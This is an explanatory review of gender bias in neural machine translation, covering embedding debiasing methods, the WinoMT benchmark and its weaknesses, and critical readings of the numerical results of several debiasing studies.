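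Subword splitting also seems to matter. When the feminine noun was a single token, "her" was more likely than "his", at 0.315 to 0.232. When it was split into three tokens, "his" was more likely, at 0.295 to 0.185. Only 10 percent of the feminine nouns were single tokens, compared with 25 percent of the masculine ones. Single-token nouns are also more frequent, though, so the difference may come from more training examples rather than from splitting.

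### When the pronoun comes after the noun

When a model translates from English to Spanish, the decoder has to write "La doctora" before it has written anything for "her", so it can't take the gender from its own earlier output. The encoder then has to connect the pronoun with the noun, as Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*.

This connection can fail even when the model translates the pronoun correctly. In one of Stanovsky and colleagues' examples, a janitor dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google Translate's Spanish version uses the masculine "el panadero" for the baker but "ella" for "she".

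*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection directly in language models tuned for translation, which have no separate encoder and process the source and the translation as one sequence. Each layer has several attention heads, which mix information between tokens in different ways. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to "he" or "she" while the model generated the noun and its article. They then switched off the top-ranked heads and checked whether the model still preferred the correct article.

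In TowerInstruct, switching off 4 of the 1,024 attention heads changed the model's preference from feminine to masculine in 74 percent of the Italian test cases, but from masculine to feminine in only 10 percent. TowerPlus, the most robust model, changed 19 to 28 percent of its feminine articles, depending on the language, and at most 1.4 percent of its masculine ones. Switching off random heads had almost no effect.

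The model seems to default to the masculine unless a feminine pronoun overrides it. If so, a debiasing method that weakens the pronoun's signal would harm translations about women much more than those about men. However, the researchers chose attention heads that attend directly to the pronoun, so they may have missed indirect routes for gender information, including ones that carry masculine gender.

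### Grammatical gender in the vectors

The decoder's tables contain words of the target language, where the gender direction is harder to interpret because even nouns for objects have a grammatical gender. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so feminine nouns occur near other feminine forms. In Italian, "viaggio" (journey) appears with "lungo" and "gita" (trip) with "lunga", both meaning "long". These different neighbours push the vectors for the two nouns apart.

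*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) projected Italian nouns onto the direction between "lui" (he) and "lei" (she). The masculine "secolo" (century) scored 0.073 and the feminine "zuppa" (soup) scored −0.079. On the corresponding English direction, "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" scored −0.10, so "zuppa" scored nearly as feminine in Italian as "nurse" did in English.

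The researchers then took 529 pairs of nouns for objects and other inanimate things, and compared the average cosine similarity of pairs with the same grammatical gender and pairs with different genders. The English translations of the same pairs show how much of the gap comes from meaning:

| | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English translations | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
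| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English translations | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

Hard debiasing reduced every Italian noun's projection onto the gender direction to zero, but it reduced the gap only from 0.057 to 0.049. Grammatical gender remains in the embeddings after debiasing, much as stereotypes do in English embeddings.

Changing the training text worked much better. When training the vectors, the researchers replaced the words around each noun with their feminine forms in Italian and their dictionary forms in German. This removed 92 percent of the excess gap in Italian and all of it in German, and the vectors matched people's similarity ratings slightly better. The method required careful work on each language's grammar, since simpler versions removed only 35 and 12 percent. It is meant for tasks where grammatical agreement is a nuisance, whereas a translation decoder needs gender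 information to put "la" before "zuppa".

Grammatical gender can also outweigh the stereotypes that researchers want to measure. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020), the association test gave a difference of 2.38 for grammatical gender in Spanish, compared with 0.13 for the career and family stereotype.

In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) tried to separate semantic gender from grammatical gender. They found one direction from pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man), as in the 2016 method, and a grammatical direction by training a classifier on about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, most of them unrelated to people. The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so they projected the grammatical direction out of the first one. On the resulting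 "semantic" direction, most Spanish objects were close to zero, while "enfermero" (male nurse) and "enfermera" (female nurse) were on opposite sides, as they should be.

A fair vector for "enfermera" therefore can't be neutral. Zhou and colleagues instead call a pair of job titles biased if one form leans further towards its gender than the other leans towards its own. In Spanish, the feminine forms were further from the centre than the masculine ones. They were also further from the English job titles in a vector space shared by both languages.

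To see whether this affects translation, they tested the vectors on analogies such as "good is to doctor as buena is to …", where the answer should be "doctora" because "buena" is feminine. They scored each question by the rank of the correct answer, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The average was 0.69 for masculine job titles and 0.21 for feminine ones. Their best treatment hard-debiased the English vectors, aligned the two languages again and then made each Spanish pair symmetrical. The averages were then 0.64 and 0.35, so much of the gap remained. The test covers single words, without a sentence that could supply the gender.

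### The WinoMT test

Stanovsky and colleagues created WinoMT to measure bias in whole translations, and it has become a standard test. Its 3,888 English sentences come from two similar sets of coreference sentences, WinoBias and Winogender. Men and women are equally common, and 240 sentences have a neutral pronoun.

The test first has a system translate every sentence. A second program, fast_align, finds the translated word for the person the pronoun refers to, and a grammar tool for the target language determines its gender. WinoMT then reports three measures:

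- Gender accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translation gives the person the correct gender.
- ΔG is the F-score for men minus the F-score for women.
- ΔS is the F-score on stereotypical sentences minus the F-score on anti-stereotypical ones. The labels come from US employment statistics, and each set has 1,584 sentences.

No single measure is enough. A system that translated everyone as masculine would get about half of the gendered sentences right. Its ΔS would be zero, because it would do equally badly on both sets, but its ΔG would be about 67. A debiasing method could therefore reduce ΔS just by making more translations masculine.

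In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems on eight languages, and two research systems on one language each. These are some of the results for Google Translate at the time:

| Target language | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 36.8 | 11.4 |

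Every system did better on stereotypical sentences in every language. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had the study's smallest gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences (ΔS), 5.3, but the largest gap between men and women (ΔG), 49.4. Microsoft Translator's German translations had the highest accuracy, 74.1 percent, and no gap between men and women, but their ΔS was 30.2.

The researchers also put a stereotyped adjective before each occupation, "pretty" for women and "handsome" for men. This helped in some sentences where the pronoun alone had failed, raising Google Translate's accuracy from 53.1 to 63.5 percent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 percent in Russian.

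### What WinoMT can miss

The sentences follow templates, so a system could learn to handle them without improving on ordinary text. The automatic labels are also imperfect. Native speakers who checked them agreed with the labels 87 percent of the time and with one another 90 percent of the time. Some words can't be labeled from their form alone, such as the French and Italian article "l'", which is the same for both genders, and the Hebrew word for "baker", whose masculine and feminine forms are spelled the same.

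WinoMT counts a translation as wrong when the grammar tool finds no gender. This happened in 9 to 13 percent of the Italian translations in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. A translator who deliberately chose neutral wording would also lose points on the gendered sentences. The study's overall accuracies match what one would get if all 240 sentences with neutral pronouns counted as errors, which would limit even a perfect Italian translator to about 94 percent.

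The stereotypes in WinoMT are also American. Limisiewicz and colleagues note that women made up 36 percent of doctors in the United States in 2021, but over 70 percent in Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia. A female doctor may count as anti-stereotypical in WinoMT even when readers of the translation would expect the doctor to be a woman.

Finally, a correct gender doesn't prove that the model used the pronoun. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna's team paired WinoMT sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and counted a pair as correct only if both translations were. OPUS-MT, an open English–Italian model, was right on 56 percent of the stereotypical sentences and 34 percent of the anti-stereotypical ones, but it got both sentences right in only 6 percent of pairs. Exactly one translation was therefore correct in about 78 percent of pairs, as one would expect if the model mostly ignored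 the pronoun.

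## Does it help to train a translation model from debiased vectors?

A translation model that associates mechanics with men may translate "friend" as male in "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a mechanic," despite the pronoun "her." One possible remedy is to start training from vectors in which "mechanic" is already gender-neutral. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) were the first to try this, in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*. Their best models almost always produced the right gender. But using debiased vectors in a different part of the model made it fail on most sentences about women, so there is little reason to attribute the successes to debiasing.

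### Ten models and three kinds of vectors

The researchers trained ten English–Spanish models on 16.6 million sentence pairs from the United Nations, the European Parliament, news and the web. All ten were Transformers, the standard encoder–decoder design based on attention. The baseline had no ready-made vectors and learned its own during training. The other nine started with one of three kinds:

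- ordinary GloVe vectors, trained on the same sentences as the translation models
- the same GloVe vectors after hard debiasing
- GN-GloVe vectors, whose training tries to confine gender to one coordinate

For each kind of vector, the researchers trained one model with the vectors in the encoder, one with them in the decoder and one with them in both. The encoder's vectors represent English words and the decoder's represent Spanish words, so debiasing required word lists in both languages. The researchers reused the 2016 lists for English, translated them into Spanish by hand and changed the pairs that didn't work in Spanish.

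### Did the translations improve?

The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases they share with a human translation. On 3,000 sentences of news, the baseline scored 29.78. These are the scores of the other nine models:

| Starting vectors | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 30.21 | 30.24 | 30.62 |
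| Hard-debiased GloVe | 30.16 | 30.09 | 29.95 |
| GN-GloVe | 29.12 | 30.13 | 30.74 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to one BLEU point, which must refer to the 0.96-point gain over the baseline from using GN-GloVe in both places. Using plain GloVe in both places gained 0.84 points, so nearly 90 percent of the improvement is available without debiasing.

Hard-debiased vectors did worse than plain GloVe in every position, by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.67 points. GN-GloVe beat plain GloVe only when used in both the encoder and the decoder, by 0.12 points, and in the encoder alone it fell 0.66 points below the baseline. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà nevertheless write that their models do not reduce translation quality. That is roughly true of the debiased models other than the one with GN-GloVe in the encoder alone, but their gain over the baseline comes mostly from pretraining.

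### Does "friend" become "amiga" or "amigo"?

To measure gender bias, the researchers wrote a test from a single template: "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk." They replaced "her" with "him", "Mary" or "John", and the job with others from a list of about 1,000 occupations. Spanish has no neutral word for "friend", so the model has to choose between "amiga" for a woman and "amigo" for a man. The table gives the percentage of sentences with the expected form:

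| Starting vectors | "her" → amiga | "him" → amigo | "Mary" → amiga | "John" → amigo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 69.5 | 99.9 |
| GloVe, encoder | 2.6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| GloVe, decoder | 95.0 | 100 | 4.0 | 100 |
| GloVe, both | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Hard-debiased, encoder | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Hard-debiased, decoder | 12.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hard-debiased, both | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
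| GN-GloVe, encoder | 100 | 100 | 7.7 | 100 |
| GN-GloVe, decoder | 97.2 | 100 | 51.8 | 100 |
| GN-GloVe, both | 99.6 | 100 | 56.4 | 100 |

The "Mary" column is the best case for debiasing. Using hard-debiased vectors in both places raised the share of "amiga" from 69.5 to 100 percent. Plain GloVe in both places raised it to 90 percent, so about two thirds of that improvement didn't require debiasing. GN-GloVe in both places, the model with the highest BLEU score, reached 56.4 percent, which was below the baseline.

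It is hard to see a consistent effect in the other rows. Six of the nine models with ready-made vectors did worse than the baseline on "Mary". With "her", hard debiasing raised the encoder-only model from 2.6 to 100 percent, but lowered the decoder-only model from 95 to 12 percent. Plain GloVe also varied from 2.6 to 100 percent depending on where it was used, so swings this large can happen without debiasing.

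The Spanish word lists alone do not seem to explain the decoder's 12 percent. A translated list might omit "amigo" and "amiga" because "friend" is not gendered in English, and hard debiasing would then remove part of the difference between them. But the model with hard-debiased vectors in both places used the same Spanish vectors and wrote "amiga" 99.9 percent of the time.

All ten models got "him" and "John" right almost every time, but a model that always wrote "amigo" would score 100 in both of those columns and 0 in the other two. The model with plain GloVe in the encoder came close to doing this, yet its BLEU score was higher than the baseline's. BLEU on ordinary news evidently doesn't reveal even a near-total failure on sentences like these.

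### Why one template can produce such large swings

The test sentences are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them provide much less evidence than 1,000 varied sentences would. A model will probably connect "her" with "friend" for almost every occupation or almost none.

A small difference in a model's probabilities can therefore become a large difference in the table. Suppose a model gives "amiga" a probability of 51 percent and "amigo" 49 percent in every sentence with "her". If it always writes the more likely word, it scores 100. If the probabilities were reversed, it would score 0, although the model would hardly have changed.

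Random variation in training could easily cause a change like that. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report one result for each model, with no repeated runs or ranges, perhaps because training a single model took three to five days on four graphics processors. Without repeats, it is unclear whether a second decoder-only model with the same hard-debiased vectors would have scored 12 percent or 100.

The published results are also inconsistent. The model with hard-debiased vectors in its encoder supposedly produced "amiga" after "her" in 100 percent of sentences, but it produced "amigo" in the paper's sample translation for a refrigeration mechanic. One sentence would hardly change the percentage, but in the same samples the model with plain GloVe in its encoder produced "amiga", which it supposedly did only 2.6 percent of the time. The researchers may have mixed up some rows.

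### The test word is not the occupation

The researchers introduce the problem with a model that translates "my friend" as "amiga" when she is a nurse and "amigo" when she is a doctor. But their own baseline translated "friend" as "amiga" after "her" for 99.8 percent of occupations, so debiasing had almost no stereotyping of "friend" to correct.

The baseline failed on about 30 percent of the sentences with "Mary", but the reason is unclear because the published percentages combine all occupations. If the failures were mostly for mechanics and engineers, stereotypes would be a likely cause. If they were spread evenly over the occupations, the model may have given too little weight to the name.

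Mary is also an unusual choice of name, because Mary–John is one of the ten pairs that define the gender direction in the 2016 method. Other women's names might give different results. Readers will probably assume that Mary is the friend in the sentence, but "amigo" would be correct if the speaker meant someone else.

Above all, the test doesn't count the gender of the occupation itself. For the refrigeration mechanic, most of the models wrote "mi amiga trabaja como mecánico de refrigeración", with a feminine friend and a masculine job title. The test scores this as a success. Only GN-GloVe in both places produced the feminine "mecánica", and it was also the only model to write "operadora" for a woman who operates a mine shuttle car. (Plain GloVe in the encoder turned her into a male operator of the space shuttle.)

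Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report that this GN-GloVe model was more accurate on the gender of occupations, especially technical ones, but they give examples instead of a percentage. This may be the study's most interesting result, since one would expect a stereotype to appear in the job title. It also conflicts with the "Mary" column, where the same model did worse than the baseline.

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls the result "a huge improvement" on the researchers' test but doesn't mention the models that got worse. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* points out that the study tested for bias only on simple synthetic sentences.

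### Training can put the gender back

The design also had a problem that a better test would not have fixed. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà let training update the pretrained vectors, so the vector for "mechanic" was gender-neutral only at the start.

Let w be the vector for "mechanic" and g the gender direction, with w·g = 0 after debiasing. At each step, training changes the vector to

new w = w − η d

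where η is a small step size and d is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The gender component is then

new w·g = −η (d·g)

Debiasing sets the gender component of the vector for "mechanic" to zero, but it stays at zero only if the training updates have no gender component. If mechanics in the training text are mostly "mecánicos", moving the vector towards the male side helps the model predict the Spanish word. A single step might move it by only 0.0003, but 1,000 such steps in the same direction would add up to a strong male lean of 0.3.

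The translation study didn't measure the vectors again after training, so it is unknown how much gender returned. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, had already tested this in coreference resolution, using a program that starts with word2vec vectors and updates them. They applied hard debiasing before training, after training or both. Their bias score is the average difference, ignoring sign, between how strongly the program links an occupation to "he" and to "she":

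| Timing of hard debiasing | Bias score | Reduction in bias | F-score on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | – | 69.1 |
| Before training | 2.50 | 15% | 68.8 |
| After training | 0.90 | 69% | 66.0 |
| Before and after | 1.38 | 53% | 66.5 |

Repeating the treatment after training reduced the bias score from 2.50 to 1.38. If the first treatment had lasted, the second would have changed nothing. Lu and colleagues conclude that the program had relearned the bias.

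In a different coreference program, which kept its vectors fixed, debiasing them beforehand reduced the bias by 32 percent. This is about twice the reduction in the program that updated its vectors, as one would expect if relearning is the problem, but the two programs differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. About two thirds of the bias remained, presumably because the rest of the network learned it from the training text or from gender information that hard debiasing had missed. Lu and colleagues found that this second program's bias grew during training as its errors on the task decreased, even though its vectors stayed the same.

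Relearning could be stronger in translation because the training data gives the model far more evidence from which to rebuild a stereotype. The coreference program learned from about 1.3 million words, while the English half of the translation data contains 428 million. The starting vectors can still influence the finished model by affecting what the other layers learn early in training, so a difference between two finished models doesn't show that the vectors in either are still neutral.

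Larger language models have a similar problem. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) measured bias every 500 steps while fine-tuning debiased models on new tasks, and found that bias rose on every task. Jin and colleagues had argued in 2021 that fine-tuning does not affect bias in debiased models, so the question is not entirely settled.

### Keeping the vectors neutral during training

One way to keep the vectors neutral during training is to freeze them. *FineDeb* (2023) does something similar in a language model. It debiases the part that computes the vectors, then freezes that part while the output layer learns to predict words in news articles. The paper reports that much of the benefit remains, though the news text may reintroduce some bias through the output layer.

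The other way is to let the vectors change but penalise any gender they acquire. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. With a single gender direction, it amounts to

λ × (sum of (w·g)² over the neutral words)

The program recalculates the penalty throughout training, so it rises as soon as a neutral word drifts towards one gender. The number λ sets the penalty's weight relative to predicting the next word. With λ at 0.5 or 1, the model's text mentioned the less expected gender more often.

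Neither experiment involved translation, and no later study appears to have trained a translation model from gender-debiased vectors, frozen or not. In the closest follow-up, *Impact of Gender Debiased Word Embeddings in Language Modeling*, Basta and Costa-jussà (2021) trained a language model on Wikipedia with plain word2vec vectors, hard-debiased vectors or no pretrained vectors. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Changing "he" to "she" in sentences such as "he is a surgeon" raised perplexity by 28 percent with plain vectors, 27 percent with debiased vectors and 24 percent with no pretrained vectors. The model without pretrained vectors also predicted the sentences best. Debiasing the vectors therefore made less difference than leaving them out.

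A translation experiment with frozen vectors would at least show whether relearning is the main obstacle. But freezing protects only the embedding table. The layers above it could still learn which occupations go with "mecánico" and which with "enfermera", because the vectors for different occupations have to remain different. Freezing could also do harm in the decoder, where training could no longer restore the difference between "amigo" and "amiga" in the table if hard debiasing had blurred it.

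## Can a finished translation model be debiased through its embeddings?

A translation model that starts training with debiased embeddings can relearn the stereotypes, a problem that debiasing after training avoids. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested this approach on OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models, by editing the embedding tables and leaving the rest of each model unchanged. The best edits raised gender accuracy by a few percentage points, and some edits lowered it. When another team retested the recommended version of hard debiasing in 2026, most of the gains were below one point.

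### Three methods and one half of WinoMT

The researchers used models that translate from English into German, Hebrew and Russian. They tested hard debiasing; INLP, which removes one gender direction after another; and LEACE, which gives female-leaning and male-leaning words the same average vector. To find the gender direction in each target language, they had native speakers translate the ten English word pairs from 2016 and replace pairs that didn't suit the language, such as Mary and John.

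WinoMT includes 1,584 sentences that contradict a gender stereotype. In one, a lawyer looks into accusations against a cashier "because she needed to understand the case". On these sentences, models without debiasing gave the person the pronoun refers to the right gender in 57.7 percent of the German translations, 45.6 percent of the Hebrew and 41.0 percent of the Russian, an average of 48.1 percent. Always choosing the masculine would score about 50 percent.

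Leaving out the stereotypical sentences makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model uses the pronoun in 20 percent of sentences, follows the stereotype in 30 percent and guesses in the other 50 percent. Debiasing then turns a third of the stereotyped choices into guesses:

| | Contradicts stereotype | Fits stereotype | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 + 0 + 25 = 45% | 20 + 30 + 25 = 75% | 60% |
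| After | 20 + 0 + 30 = 50% | 20 + 20 + 30 = 70% | 60% |

Accuracy on the sentences that contradict the stereotype rises by five points, although the model uses the pronoun no more often than before. The change would still be fairer because it spreads the mistakes more evenly, but the translations would be no more accurate overall. The 2024 study reports only the equivalent of the first column, so its gains could be of this kind.

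### Which words should the method change?

Hard debiasing works on whole words, but OPUS-MT's tables contain subword tokens. The researchers compared three settings:

- changing every token in the vocabulary
- changing every token that forms part of a job title on their list
- changing only the job titles that the model stores as a single token

Changing every token's embedding garbled the translations so badly that gender scores became meaningless. The researchers don't explain why. One likely reason is that the embedding tables also hold vectors for pronouns, articles, punctuation marks and word fragments, and the model's layers have learned to work with those particular vectors.

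The vectors' lengths may also have contributed. The 2016 method rescales every vector to length 1, which does little harm when a program only compares cosines. But a decoder scores each token by the inner product of its current vector and the token's vector in the output table, so a longer vector can get a higher score. Suppose the decoder's current vector is (2, 1), and two tokens have the output vectors (3, 0) and (0.8, 0.4). Their scores are 6 and 2. After rescaling, they are 2 and about 2.24, so the model writes the second token instead of the first, even though nothing about gender has changed. The study doesn't say whether its version of hard debiasing included the rescaling, so this is only a possible cause.

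The other two settings produced readable translations:

| Gender accuracy | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| All tokens of job titles | 60.9% | 48.3% | 41.0% |
| Single-token job titles only | 61.9% | 48.4% | 41.2% |

The researchers conclude that changing only single-token job titles works best, perhaps because the pieces of a split word don't carry the same gender information as the whole word. This fits the way hard debiasing works, but the evidence is weak outside German. Out of 1,584 sentences, this method did better than changing all the tokens by about 16 sentences in German, 2 in Hebrew and 3 in Russian.

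Each figure in the lower two rows is also the best result from any choice of embedding table, using either hard debiasing or INLP. Picking the best result after seeing the test scores tends to exaggerate the gain, since some of it may be luck. The figures exclude LEACE, which is clear from the table's caption in the published version but not in the preprint. The numbers are the same in both.

### Which table should it change?

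The study edited each of the model's three embedding tables separately and averaged gender accuracy over the three languages. The untreated average was 48.1 percent, and these are the averages after each edit:

| Method | In the encoder's input table | In the decoder's input table | In the decoder's output table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 49.6% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| INLP | 43.2% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
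| LEACE | 43.4% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

Hard debiasing helped only at the encoder input, where it gained 1.5 points. LEACE, which erases gender more thoroughly, lost 4.7 points there but gained 5.7 in the decoder, the largest improvement in the study. Knowing how thoroughly a method erases gender is therefore not enough to decide where in the model to apply it.

Hard debiasing gave the same averages whichever decoder table was edited, and so did LEACE. Many Transformer models use a single table for both purposes, so editing one may also have edited the other. If that happened here, the last two columns don't provide independent evidence. But INLP gave slightly different results for the two tables, which casts some doubt on this explanation.

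The figures don't entirely match the results for each language. The best German, Hebrew and Russian results for hard debiasing and INLP average 50.5 percent, but INLP applied to the decoder output alone averages 50.7 percent. No single setting can average more than the best results for each language, so the two tables must come from slightly different set-ups. The discrepancy is small, but some of the differences between methods are small too.

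LEACE's gain also has the least support from other checks. The study reports no separate significance result for LEACE, the manual check covered only hard debiasing, and the 2026 retest didn't include LEACE. The main test omits stereotypical sentences, so it is unclear whether LEACE made the models better at using the pronoun or merely weakened their tendency to use one form of a job title.

The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU on 1,000 to 3,003 ordinary sentences per language. Hard debiasing and LEACE lowered the scores slightly. Where INLP improved gender accuracy, it also lowered translation quality, which suggests that it removed information needed for translation.

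### Does linearity explain the difference?

The researchers suggest that INLP and LEACE work best at the decoder output because both methods are linear and the output table comes after all the non-linear layers. They argue that hard debiasing is different because it uses a "non-linear PCA component".

This explanation doesn't match the formulas. PCA finds the gender direction g, but the method then removes it by projection:

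P(w) = w − (w·g) g

A transformation is linear if it gives the same result whether one applies it before or after adding vectors or multiplying them by a number. Projection passes this test:

P(2w + 3v) = 2w + 3v − ((2w + 3v)·g) g = 2P(w) + 3P(v)

INLP also removes directions by projection, so the two methods are both linear but choose the directions differently. LEACE multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so it is linear apart from the constant.

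Neutralising a word is linear except for the rescaling to length 1. Doubling the word's vector w before rescaling doesn't change the result, whereas a linear operation would double it. Equalising pairs such as "she" and "he" is also non-linear because it involves a square root, but it applies to gendered pairs rather than job titles.

The results also don't support the explanation that the decoder's non-linear layers prevent linear methods from working. LEACE reached 53.8 percent at the decoder input as well, and that embedding table comes before all of those layers. If the explanation were right, LEACE should have done much worse there than at the decoder output.

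A more plausible explanation is that the tables contain different words. Editing the English job titles in the encoder's table can leave the model to take the gender from the pronoun. The decoder's tables contain words such as "Arzt" and "Ärztin", the German words for a male and a female doctor, so an edit there directly affects the choice between the two forms. This could explain why the best method depends on the table, but not why INLP and LEACE did so much worse than no treatment in the encoder. They may have removed something else that the model needed to recognise the job titles, but nobody has tested this.

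### Why did Russian gain so little?

The gains were 4.2 points in German, 2.8 in Hebrew and 0.2 (only about three sentences) in Russian. The study's text gives 3.7 for German in both versions, which doesn't match its table.

The researchers link this to the share of job titles that are single tokens, which was 83 percent for German, 65 percent for Hebrew and 59 percent for Russian. They attribute the low Russian share to the language's rich morphology. Russian nouns change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a job title appears in many forms, and each form is rarer than the word as a whole.

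The gains follow the same order as the shares, but three languages would do so by chance one time in six. The sizes of the gains match the shares less well. German's share exceeds Hebrew's by 18 percentage points, and its gain is 1.4 points larger. Hebrew's share exceeds Russian's by only 6 percentage points, but its gain is 2.6 points larger. Something other than splitting probably limited Russian's gain.

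The encoder reads English, so Russian word endings directly affect only the decoder's tables. The study doesn't report which table produced the best result for each language. If the Russian result came from the encoder, Russian noun forms can't be why the method changed too few words.

The reported significance tests don't settle whether the Russian gain is real, because they combine results from several settings. For example, the p-value for the encoder input is 5.42 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the edits there almost certainly changed gender accuracy. But in the encoder, INLP lowered accuracy more than hard debiasing raised it, so the p-value may mainly reflect a decline. The tests also treat the sentences as independent, although the same few dozen job titles recur throughout them.

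### What changed in the Hebrew translations?

To check the automatic scores, the researchers examined Hebrew translations from before and after hard debiasing. They chose the version that edits single-token job titles in the encoder, because it changed more translations than any other version of hard debiasing. Even so, only 184 of the 1,584 translations changed at all:

| Effect on the person the pronoun refers to | Share of changed translations | Approximate number |
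|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender corrected | 32% | 59 |
| Right gender made wrong | 3% | 6 |
| No change in gender | 65% | 120 |

The method corrected about ten times as many genders as it made wrong, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of the grammar tool. The improvement is small, though, since 59 corrections amount to about 7 percent of the roughly 860 untreated Hebrew translations that the automatic test had marked as wrong.

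In some of the remaining sentences, debiasing changed the gender of the person the pronoun didn't refer to. One example was "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit." Here "she" is the salesperson, but the translation of "auditor" changed from masculine to feminine. The sentence leaves the auditor's gender open, so this isn't a mistake, but it shows that weakening a stereotype can make a feminine form more likely without connecting it to the pronoun.

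### The 2026 retest

Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, applied the recommended version of hard debiasing to OPUS-MT again, editing single-token job titles in the encoder. They translated WinoMT into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian:

| Gender accuracy | Stereotypical, before | Stereotypical, after | Anti-stereotypical, before | Anti-stereotypical, after |
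|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67.95% | 68.13% | 52.10% | 52.95% |
| French | 64.27% | 64.79% | 46.55% | 48.10% |
| Ukrainian | 45.34% | 46.12% | 34.20% | 34.15% |
| Russian | 48.57% | 48.42% | 33.27% | 33.38% |

The paper's main table labels its figures as accuracy on all sentences with a stated gender, but the appendix gives the same figures for stereotypical sentences alone. Its overall accuracies are consistent only with the appendix's label, so the main comparison leaves out the sentences where debiasing should help most. Including them makes the method look slightly better in Spanish and French, but only the French gain of 1.55 points, or about 25 sentences, is larger than one point.

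In those two languages, accuracy rose on both kinds of sentence. So, unlike in the invented example, hard debiasing in the encoder doesn't seem to raise accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences by lowering it on stereotypical ones. Translation quality barely changed. In Spanish, for example, the score from COMET, a program that rates translations, fell from 84.90 to 84.86.

Russian is the only language for which both studies report WinoMT results. Without debiasing, OPUS-MT got 41.0 percent of the anti-stereotypical sentences right in the first study and 33.3 percent in the second. This gap is probably due to different model versions or grammar tools. It is larger than any gain from debiasing in either study, so accuracies from different set-ups aren't safe to compare.

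Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested mGeNTE, a collection of 1,500 sentences that wasn't designed around stereotypes. Among the sentences with a stated gender, debiasing changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points in Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. In German, where the 2024 study had its best single-language result, accuracy fell from 69.20 to 68.93 percent. The method may have had little to correct in these sentences, but the small changes also mean that a gain on WinoMT doesn't necessarily carry over to other text.

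### Does the model hesitate when the gender is open?

When a sentence leaves the gender open, the masculine and feminine forms are both correct, so accuracy can't measure bias, even in a model that always chooses the masculine. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore measured how varied a model's translations were.

A translation model gives many possible translations some probability, so a program can draw different ones at random. The researchers drew 128 for each sentence and compared their meanings with a separate language model. For each translation, they calculated

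surprisal = −log(average similarity to the sampled translations)

The sentence's entropy is the average surprisal over all 128 translations. If the translations are all the same, their average similarity is 1 and the entropy is 0. If half are masculine and half feminine, and two translations count as fully similar when their genders match and not at all similar otherwise, the average similarity is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. The actual measure allows degrees of similarity, so differences in verbs, adjectives and other wording also count.

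By this measure, a fair model should have higher entropy when the gender is open than when a pronoun states it. The researchers express the difference as

relative entropy = (entropy with gender stated − entropy with gender open) / (average of the two)

A negative value is therefore good. These are the WinoMT results before and after debiasing:

| | Gender stated | Gender open | Relative entropy |
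|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 → 0.97 | 1.12 → 0.89 | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| French | 1.79 → 1.21 | 1.43 → 1.08 | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 → 1.98 | 2.16 → 2.15 | −0.10 → −0.09 |
| Russian | 1.56 → 1.05 | 1.68 → 0.97 | −0.08 → 0.08 |

The researchers count Spanish and French as improvements because relative entropy fell. But the debiased models' translations became less varied when no gender was stated, though they should have become more varied. Relative entropy fell only because translations with a stated gender lost even more variety. Russian got worse by both measures.

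Three versions of one sentence show what this means in practice. The first is "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", and the others replace "she" with "he" or "they". With "he", the untreated models made the mechanic masculine in all four languages. These are the results for the other two pronouns:

| | "she", before | "she", after | "they", before | "they", after |
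|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 43 of 128 feminine | 55 of 128 feminine | masculine | masculine |
| French | some feminine | little change | masculine | masculine |
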